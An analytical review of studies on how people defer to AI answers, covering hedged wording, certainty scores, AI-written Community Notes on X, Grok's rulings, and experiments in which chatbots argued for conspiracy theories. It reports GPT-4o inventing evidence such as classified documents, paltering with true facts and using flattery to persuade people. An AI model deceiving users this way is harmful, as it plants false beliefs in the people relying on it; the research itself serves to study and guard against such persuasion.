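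Deference is hard to measure when people misread the AI's position, because someone who follows the position they think it took appears to have rejected the AI. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of all cases, but away from the position they believed it had taken in only 12.2%. The same problem could affect any experiment where the chatbot gives no clear verdict, including the headline experiment, where ChatGPT's replies were often so vague that the researchers had to classify them by hand.

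Misreading explains only some of the moves away from the AI, since by the published rates about 60% came from people who had understood it. Some of these moves may have been accidental, as shifting the slider by a single point counted. But hedged answers produced about five more moves away per hundred than the other two tones did, which suggests that some people took the AI's doubt as a reason to believe the opposite. The effects of the "unsure" and "unverifiable" verdicts on false headlines were similarly unpredictable.

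### When a hedge helps

In 2024, hedging looked like a promising way to keep people from accepting AI answers too readily. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment from that year by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced acceptance of wrong answers. They also cite Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that hedges made people more likely to check an answer for themselves. But hedging helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

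Suppose a chatbot gives 100 true-or-false verdicts, of which 80 are right. Suppose also that people accept 90% of its unhedged verdicts and 50% of its hedged ones, and have no other way to tell which verdicts are right. The table compares a chatbot that never hedges with two that each hedge 20 verdicts.

| Verdicts with a hedge | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final accuracy |
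|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 16 right, 4 wrong | 82% | 82% | 69% |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 85% | 70% | 74% |

In the second row, the chatbot hedges a fifth of its right verdicts and a fifth of its wrong ones. The hedges carry no information, so they lower acceptance of both equally, and accuracy falls. In the third row it hedges half of its wrong verdicts but only an eighth of its right ones, and people now accept fewer of its errors. In general, if a hedge lowers acceptance by d,

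a(right) − a(wrong) = d × (share of wrong verdicts hedged − share of right verdicts hedged)

The third row gives 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.15, which is the gap between 85% and 70%. When the two shares are equal, the gap is zero however strongly people react to hedges.

Even with informative hedges, final accuracy is 74%, the same as with no hedges. Rejecting hedged verdicts and taking the opposite answer improves accuracy only if most of those verdicts are wrong, and here half are right.

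Hedges do more good if people respond by looking the answer up. In both the second and third rows, people decline ten of the 20 hedged verdicts. Checking those ten would reveal two errors in the second row and five in the third. An uninformative hedge can still prompt useful checking, but it wastes more of people's time than an informative one.

For factual claims, Wu and colleagues hedged only correct answers. A hedge could therefore only put people off correct answers, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit from hedging. It measures d, but not whether real hedges appear on the answers that warrant them.

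### Certainty scores and explanations

Warren and colleagues did include wrong answers. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims with help from an AI system that predicted whether the claim was true or false and gave a certainty score. The researchers chose the claims so that scores above and below 50% appeared equally often with right and wrong predictions. The score therefore did not indicate which predictions were right, like the hedges in the second row of the table.

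Participants still followed the system's certainty, using 62.6% of its high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones. They also felt surer of their own decisions when its certainty was high. Following the certainty could not by itself have helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, so they must have used something else to do that, such as the evidence, the explanations or what they already knew.

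The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of three types of explanation. The first gave the reasons for the verdict. The second gave the reasons for the system's uncertainty by listing passages in the evidence that raised or lowered its certainty. The third only restated the verdict and score in a sentence.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Gap (points) |
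|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. On average, the group that read about uncertainty used fewer wrong predictions and fewer right ones than the group that read reasons for the verdict, and it was less than 3 points better at telling the two apart. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing or contradictory. Others found that explanations of either kind exposed errors in the system's reasoning.

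Participants chose between using a prediction and doing more research, which affects how to read these figures. Someone who chose more research might have thought the AI was wrong, or thought it was probably right but wanted to be sure. In early trials the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, but people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

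Participants could choose extra research without having to do it, so the choice took no effort. A busy person with a real question might accept more predictions. The 35.7% average for wrong predictions therefore isn't directly comparable with the 80% of wrong puzzle answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where participants had to give an answer of their own.

People may also have misunderstood the score, which reflected how widely the model's probabilities were spread over "true", "false" and "not enough information". In one example, the system assessed the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, and judged it false with 31% certainty. Someone who read this as a 31% probability that the claim was false could reasonably conclude that it was more likely true than false.

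People often seem to be confused about what confidence scores mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about them. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

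The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults an AI answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources, while others saw only the answer. These indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Outside an experiment people often never learn this, so the small effects could last. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The study measured people's impressions, not whether they would have acted on the answer.

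### Letting people see the evidence

Warren and colleagues showed each prediction beside two evidence documents that participants could click to open. About 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 31.0% for the certainty score. They partly used explanations in place of the documents. Of the people without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% in the two groups that had them.

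People rarely look at evidence this closely when it is a link to another site. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 308 people after a smaller study in which participants treated contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. According to Warren and colleagues, people in the experiment overrelied less on answers with sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The mere presence of respectable sources may therefore partly explain this reduction. That would be a problem with a chatbot that cites good sources for claims they do not support.

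The experiment with certainty scores can't show whether the evidence helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, because everyone had access to the documents, with no comparison group. It also used only four right and four wrong predictions, and participants may have done well simply because the wrong ones were easy to spot. It does give good grounds for thinking that people will read short evidence placed in front of them.

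Reading evidence doesn't guarantee good judgment. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. One said that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually led them to side with the AI, although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable. This may also partly explain why detailed answers were so persuasive in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where detail meant more statistics and citations. Invented figures might have been just as persuasive, but the researchers did not test any.

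In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people still overrelied on a chatbot when they could consult any other source, and they also doubted some of its correct answers. The study gave 199 participants six difficult questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and a browser extension recorded which sites participants visited.

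Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing views, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, so hedged wording can't direct either group's attention to the doubtful ones. Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not, but people chose their own sources, so other differences between them could explain this.

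In the same experiment, Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a warm, friendly chatbot and others a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. This is a clearer case of misplaced deference than a response to confident wording, because confidence could in principle indicate that an answer is right, while warmth does not.

### Whether a confident tone means a right answer

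Confident wording is informative only if models are right more often when they use it. Rathi and colleagues tested this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin with GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each language after seeing examples that paired answers with phrases such as "I think it might be" or "I have no doubt that it is". Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and software trained on their ratings classified Llama's phrases.

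GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but about 15% of its strongly confident answers were wrong. The Llama models were about equally accurate however confident they sounded. The larger model got roughly 33% of the English questions wrong overall and 36% of those it answered with strong confidence, so trusting its confident answers more than its hesitant ones would not have helped a reader.

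The researchers then tested how people respond to these phrases. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom were also fluent in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of an AI answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer later. The rest of the response was hidden, so only the wording could influence them.

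| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly confident answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a person who meets a strongly confident answer will rely on it and be misled, which they call the overreliance risk. For the smaller Llama model, it reached 55% in Japanese. The estimate multiplies a rate from people's responses to geography questions by a rate from the models' errors on exam questions, so it is only a rough guide to any real use. It also leaves out how often a model sounds strongly confident. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so people using it in Japanese would meet fewer confident errors than the table alone suggests.

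Those hedges gave less protection than one might expect, because the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The researchers suggest that readers discount hedging in Japanese because it is customary. That would be sensible, since a phrase that appears on most answers doesn't help readers tell which ones are doubtful. But participants also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so they may just have been more willing to rely on the AI in that language.

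These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. A model can signal doubt through its tone, but it does so most clearly by declining to answer. The less often it guesses instead of declining, the safer its answers are to accept.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on half of the other 40 and declines the rest, so 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the other 40, so two of its 62 answers are wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would be misled 25% of the time by the first model and about 3% of the time by the second. Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so a low rate of guessing doesn't by itself make a model's answers the most reliable.

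## AI rulings beside crowd-written Community Notes

Contributors to X's Community Notes program rate AI-written corrections at least as helpful as human ones, although they can see from a label which notes an AI wrote. Li and Bakker tested this in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) by having an AI system write notes on real posts. X displays a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so the ratings are a field measure of whether both political sides accept a correction. They are weaker evidence that people defer to AI, because they don't show what raters believed before reading the note.

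### How a note reaches the public

A contributor who considers a post misleading writes a short note explaining why, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and if the score is high enough, X displays the note beneath the post for everyone. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify. Most notes never qualify, so ordinary users don't see them.

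The algorithm does more than count votes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that under majority rule a partisan bloc could promote the notes it liked and suppress the rest. X's algorithm instead estimates each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings. These estimates line up closely with left and right, although nobody tells the algorithm which party a contributor supports. It then finds the values that best fit this equation:

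predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If mainly one side likes a note, the slant term absorbs that support. The note's score is the helpfulness term alone.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning contributors rate two notes. In the left-leaning group, 95% rate the first note helpful, compared with 35% in the right-leaning group, while 75% of each group rate the second note helpful. On a simple count, the first note ranks higher, with 83% to the second's 75%. But if the two groups are equally far from the center, the equation implies that a centrist would find the first note helpful only about 65% of the time. The second note scores higher because it has no slant and its estimate stays at 75%.

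A high score is good evidence that people with opposing views approve of a note. It doesn't show the note changed their minds, since many may already have thought the post misleading. Contributors also volunteer their time to fact-check, so other users may react differently.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran their note-writing system from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search the web and X, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The system wrote no note for about 36% of posts, mostly because they did not seem misleading. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. These notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

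X displayed 18.0% of the human notes but only 13.1% of the AI notes. The gap may reflect timing more than quality. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. The algorithm pulls a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings, so a good AI note could go undisplayed because it was late.

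Li and Bakker dealt with this problem in two ways. In their main analysis, they compared individual ratings instead of the scores, since a person can find a late note just as helpful as an early one. The table gives the average share of helpful ratings per note.

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 13 |
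| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 6 |

The results were similar on the 814 posts that had both kinds of note. But a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and notes gave a less even picture. It counted a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. If v is the rater's viewpoint, negative for left and positive for right, the model's estimate was

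AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

AI notes have a rating advantage over human ones of about a tenth of the scale for a centrist and for someone on the left with v = −0.5. The advantage is only 0.01 for someone equally far to the right, and beyond about v = 0.55 the model predicts lower ratings for AI notes than for human ones. Li and Bakker describe the advantage as holding across the political spectrum. The group averages support them, but the advantage seems to disappear among strongly right-leaning contributors.

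In the second analysis, Li and Bakker kept only the contributors who had rated every note on a post, so that competing notes had the same judges. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. When they ran X's algorithm on these ratings alone, AI notes scored slightly higher on average than human notes (0.21 against 0.18). About the same share would have qualified for display (2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes, not a significant difference). Reading order could still have affected the ratings, because someone who has just learned the facts from one note may find the next one less useful.

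Contributors who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. The larger differences in the table probably arise partly because different people rated different notes. Contributors probably found AI notes about as acceptable as human ones, perhaps slightly more so.

### Approval of the text or deference to the AI

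Contributors could see that an AI had written the notes. Li and Bakker say that X labeled them clearly, and Miller and colleagues describe the label as purple text on the rating form. Each rating is therefore a response to both the text and the label, and Li and Bakker could not separate their effects because they did not show anyone the same note without the label.

The reasons contributors ticked suggest that the text mattered. Those who found a note at least somewhat helpful credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and with unbiased language slightly more often (48.3% against 45.5%). But when Li and Bakker adjusted for each note's length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone, the AI advantage among centrists fell only from 0.104 to 0.088. The rest could come from better arguments, which these measures miss, or from the label.

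Contributors did not approve AI notes automatically. Those who were less than fully satisfied called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes with plain errors, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and raters voted each one down. Li and Bakker did not check how many wrong AI notes contributors approved, so their data can't be used to estimate how much people overrelied on the AI.

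### AI systems that learn from the raters

AI systems have since become the main source of displayed notes. According to the R Street Institute, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and X displayed 18.0% of their notes compared with 8.9% of human ones. By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of all displayed notes. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. A Community Note is therefore often an AI verdict that people have approved. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, so when Grok's verdict contradicts a note, both may come from similar models.

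The Community Writer does well partly because X designed it to win approval. Miller and colleagues trained one of its models on data about which notes people had found helpful, and the system deletes notes whose early ratings look poor. Training on human judgments in this way can reward convincing errors. Requiring approval from both sides gives some protection against errors that flatter one party, but much less against errors that both sides find plausible.

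Contributors can also correct an AI draft before it reaches the public. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Ratings improved most when a revision adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim, so at least some contributors were checking the substance, not just the wording. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI systems alone, largely because too few contributors rated them.

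### Grok's replies and the crowd's notes

Grok's replies need no approval before they appear, so they usually come before Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues studied exchanges in which people asked Grok about 69,157 different posts. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. The first displayed note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. However, usually few people other than the one who asked saw Grok's early answer.

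Few posts drew both a Grok reply and a note. Contributors wrote notes on 4.9% of the posts, and on 10.0% of those that people had asked Grok to verify, but most of these notes never appeared publicly. Wack and Warren, who looked only at verification requests in early 2026, found that 15.6% of the posts had notes and 3.3% had notes that were publicly displayed. Grok's answer is therefore the only ruling that X offers on most questioned posts.

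People may have begun to ask Grok instead of writing notes. Renault and colleagues, as cited by Glauser, observed that note submissions fell substantially around the time Grok's bot launched in March 2025. Wack and Warren's yearly counts also fell, from about 1.05 million notes in 2024 to 0.81 million in 2025. But the program was shrinking in other ways too. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4%. The number writing in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 even though Japanese users could also ask Grok, so Grok did not drive contributors away everywhere.

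Bobek and colleagues found no sign of such an effect on individual posts. After they adjusted for a post's popularity, topic and author, the number of times people had asked Grok about it did not predict whether users would request a note or whether X would display one. But every post in their data had prompted at least one question to Grok, so their comparison could miss a site-wide fall in contributor activity caused by Grok's launch. The drop in submissions is suggestive, but it coincided with other changes, so Grok's effect on note-writing remains uncertain.

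### When Grok and a note disagree

Grok and Community Notes usually agree when both have ruled on a post. Wack and Warren's data include posts with both a displayed note, which always marks a post as misleading, and a true-or-false verdict from Grok. Grok rated about 81% of these posts false and the other 152 true. An AI model that classified the notes on those 152 posts found that 57% rejected the post's central claim, while 37% objected only to its framing, a detail or missing context. One of the notes in the second group began with the statement that "the core story is true". Grok and the note therefore contradicted each other outright on roughly one in nine posts with both rulings.

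Readers don't see disagreements in the other direction, where Grok judges a post false but contributors consider it accurate. Contributors can write a note defending the post, but X's rules prevent such notes from being displayed. In Wack and Warren's data, contributors had written them on 6.6% of the posts that Grok judged false, or about 600 posts, and 62% of the ratings were "helpful". Some of these contributors were no doubt mistaken, but when Grok wrongly calls a true post false, contributors can't publicly correct it with a Community Note. In the headline experiment, that kind of error caused the clearest overreliance.

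Nobody seems to have tested what people believe when an AI ruling and a crowd-written note conflict. Wack and Warren did not observe beliefs, and Bobek and colleagues leave the question of how users weigh Grok's answers against notes to future research. Related experiments test corrections given after an AI has misled someone, but their participants don't face two rival rulings on the same post.

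Either Grok or a Community Note could persuade more people. A note sits directly beneath the post, and people with different politics have approved it, whereas Republicans and Democrats react differently to Grok's name. But Grok usually answers first, and the person who asked may make up their mind before the note appears or never return to see it. A good experiment would show people Grok's ruling, a note, both or neither, and vary which of the two was right. Without that variation, it could measure which source people prefer but not whether they can tell when to switch sources.

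Existing field data could give a first indication. Miller and colleagues cite research by Isaac Slaughter and others in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A smaller drop where Grok had already rated the post true would suggest that its ruling had weakened the note. This evidence would be indirect, because Grok probably makes such mistakes on more plausible posts, which people might keep sharing anyway.

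## A chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory and is then corrected

A chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as well as it can talk them out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 Americans and had a second AI correct what the first AI had told people. After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers had also told them that the first AI might have misled them, and nobody received a false correction, so the result can't show whether people were persuaded by the evidence or believed whichever AI spoke last.

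### The debunking study of 2024

These studies follow a well-known experiment in which an AI argued only against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of the starting level. In the first study, the reduction had not faded two months later.

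In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis, which they said gave results of similar size and significance. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact figures may change slightly, but the main finding seems likely to hold.

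The paper left open whether AI would be as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood, but one result offers a hint. In 1.2% of cases, about 26 people, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The AI was instructed to argue against these too, but belief in them did not fall significantly, and the effect differed significantly from the effect on belief in the other theories. Participants may have recognized a bad argument. But GPT-4 Turbo may also have argued less forcefully against something its training data showed to be true, and 26 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

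### Arguing for and against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the question directly. The first version of their paper, in January 2026, had three studies and the title *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They could then randomly assign the same kind of person to either side. If they had compared committed believers with committed sceptics, differences between the groups could have explained the results.

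Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it had been instructed to persuade them. They could send it up to ten messages. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively. Study 3 added an instruction to use only accurate information.

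| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | +14 | −12 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | +12 | −13 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful (Study 3) | +5 | −11 |

In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the averages do not show. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it had some merit, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it.

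Part of that gap may come from the scale. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. The average participant started at about 55, so more people probably lacked the room to rise. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of an advantage for truth than it looks.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also found little sign that true answers were more persuasive than false ones. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, some participants had an AI that was right on the first four questions. On the fifth, it moved their confidence toward its answer by about 45 points on average, and by 46 when that answer was false, although only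 24 people were given a false answer after four correct ones. Across four experiments, true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own.

Neither set of experiments measures deference alone, because the AI gave reasons. But invented evidence persuades people only if they defer to the AI about whether it exists, however carefully they then reason from it. One participant in Study 1 was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The AI cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests of air samples, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

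### The misleading AI made a better impression

People in Study 1 liked the AI better when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They rated it 6.2 out of 10 for how much new information it gave, compared with 5.1 for the AI that argued against. They also found it more collaborative and its arguments slightly stronger, but rated its bias about the same. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 when the AI argued against the theory.

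One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory supported their judgment, while one that argued against it challenged them. Jones and colleagues likewise found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The differences in ratings are modest, but a developer who trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward it for misleading people.

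People generally inclined toward conspiracy theories were harder to talk out of one. Political views had no consistent link to how much people's beliefs changed, and neither did their prior trust in AI. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, belief fell further among those who trusted AI more.

### What the correction proves

In Study 1, everyone who had heard the case for the theory then read a notice saying that the AI might have given them false information, and answered questions checking that they understood it. Next they talked to another AI, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had reached 99% confidence about the aircraft dropped to 10%.

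It is encouraging that people did not cling to beliefs they had just been persuaded of, even though many had found the misleading AI impressive. But several explanations fit the drop equally well. The rebuttals may have convinced people on their merits, or people may have moved toward whichever AI they heard from last. The notice may also have caused much of the drop before the second AI wrote anything, since it came from the researchers and discredited the first AI. People who had just confirmed that they understood the notice could also easily guess which way the researchers expected their next rating to move.

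To test whether people respond to the truth or just believe whoever spoke last, some participants would need to hear a sound case against the theory and then a false "correction", with the same sort of notice.

| First AI | Second AI | If people follow the better evidence | If people follow the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the theory | Rebuts false claims (tested) | Belief falls | Belief falls |
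| Argues against the theory | "Rebuts" true claims (not tested) | Belief stays low | Belief rises |

Both explanations predict the same result in the condition the researchers tested. Study 4 came closer to the missing condition by giving both groups the corrective conversation. The people whom the AI had talked out of a theory stayed sceptical, but the second AI again rebutted only false claims, so they did not have to resist a new argument for the theory. The missing condition raises an obvious ethical objection, but the researchers could have ended it with a true correction, as they did for the people they misled first.

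In the first conversations, people's beliefs moved about equally far whether the AI argued for or against the theory, so they showed little sensitivity to the truth. It would be surprising if they became more sensitive to it a few minutes later without help from the notice.

The correction more than reversed the rise in belief, leaving people 5.8 points below their starting level. But people who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below theirs, about six points lower. This gap is some evidence against the simplest version of the last-speaker explanation, since the two groups should have ended up closer together if only the last conversation counted. Some of the first AI's influence may have survived the correction, or the second AI may have been less persuasive because its job was to rebut particular claims, not to argue against the whole theory.

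Experiments by Jones and colleagues give a reason to suspect that the notice mattered. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. People became wary after an outside source showed them the AI's errors, but they did not detect those errors by talking to it.

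The correction in Study 1 came within minutes, while participants still had the false claims fresh in mind. Outside an experiment, nobody tells people that a chatbot has just misled them. A Community Note, for instance, usually reaches readers many hours after the post, and it does not cover what a chatbot may have told them in private. Study 1 therefore shows that people can abandon new false beliefs under favorable conditions, but not how many of those beliefs would persist after an ordinary correction a week later.

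### Telling the AI to be truthful

In Study 3, the researchers again told GPT-4o to persuade participants, but to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, about a third of the rise in the first two studies. Its arguments against the theories were as persuasive as before, or nearly so.

The instruction worked partly by making the AI change sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-4o didn't do so. Some of these conversations opened in favor of the theory and turned against it as the AI laid out the facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in this group. If e is the average rise in the other 85%, then

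0.85 × e − 0.15 × 14 = 4.6

so e is about 8 points. When the AI did argue for the theory, the instruction therefore weakened it by only about a third, compared with the 12 points that the same model achieved in Study 2. The rest of the reduction came from conversations in which it ended up debunking the theory. This is a rough calculation, and the theories that GPT-4o wouldn't defend may have been the least defensible ones.

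An AI can still raise belief in a conspiracy theory by about 8 points without lying, because true facts can mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a web-searching model from Perplexity to score the accuracy of every factual claim from 0 to 100. With the standard GPT-4o, claims averaged 77 in conversations promoting a theory and 89 in those debunking one. The truthfulness instruction brought both averages to about 90. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 13 points in Study 1, 10 in Study 2 and 8 in Study 3.

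The researchers call this tactic "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. An AI can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave out everything that makes the present accusation implausible. Someone who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong. They would have to notice what was missing, which is hard without already knowing the subject.

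The safeguard also depends on whoever writes the AI's instructions. It protects people when a company wants its chatbot to be truthful but worries that users or advertisers will push it toward persuasion. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave the safeguard out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a defense against determined misuse.

A model can also refuse without any such instruction. Study 4 tested newer models, and the results depended on which one people talked to. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it mostly argued against the theory. Chatbots therefore don't have to promote falsehoods as readily as GPT-4o did. But when a model declines to make a misleading case, its users are safer but no better at recognizing such a case, and they may still encounter it from another model.

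### A conversation or a fact sheet

In all these studies people talked with the AI, so none of them shows whether a written correction would have worked as well. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They tested 472 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 who held such beliefs about the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment took place within two weeks of the event, when little debunking material existed.

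Half of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory. A quarter read a 15-point fact sheet that cited news organizations such as the Associated Press and Fox News. The rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table shows the effect of the debunking conversation compared with each alternative, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Trump: against irrelevant chat | Trump: against fact sheet | Kirk: against irrelevant chat | Kirk: against fact sheet |
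|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (not significant) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | +5.1 | +2.2 (not significant) |

The fact sheet did very little to reduce people's belief in their own theories. Subtracting the second figure from the first in each pair implies that it reduced belief by about 1.4 points more than a chat about pets did after the Trump shooting, and by about 1.0 point more after the Kirk killing. Republicans held the conspiracy beliefs more strongly at the start, but the effect of the conversation did not reliably differ by party.

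A conversation differs from a fact sheet in several ways, and the experiments did not test them separately. The AI could respond to each person's own reasons, and people spent about seven minutes with it on average. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it also relied less on evidence than AI had in earlier debunking conversations and more often urged people not to draw conclusions yet. That advice is reasonable when little is known, but it would sound just as reasonable if there really had been a plot. The researchers acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, but neither experiment tested whether people would resist the AI in such a case.

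Earlier work suggests that facts matter to the AI's success when they are available. *Just the facts* (2025), by the three researchers behind the 2024 experiment, tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people and found that most changes made little difference. Costello, Rabb and colleagues say this line of research identified relevant facts and evidence as the key to the AI's success. If so, the fact sheet may have failed because its 15 points were not the ones each reader needed.

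But conversation can also make false answers more persuasive. Jones and colleagues compared their AI conversations with one-line hints that gave only the AI's answer, which is close to a pure test of deference. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the hints. True hints were no more persuasive than false ones, as one would expect when people have only the verdict to go on.

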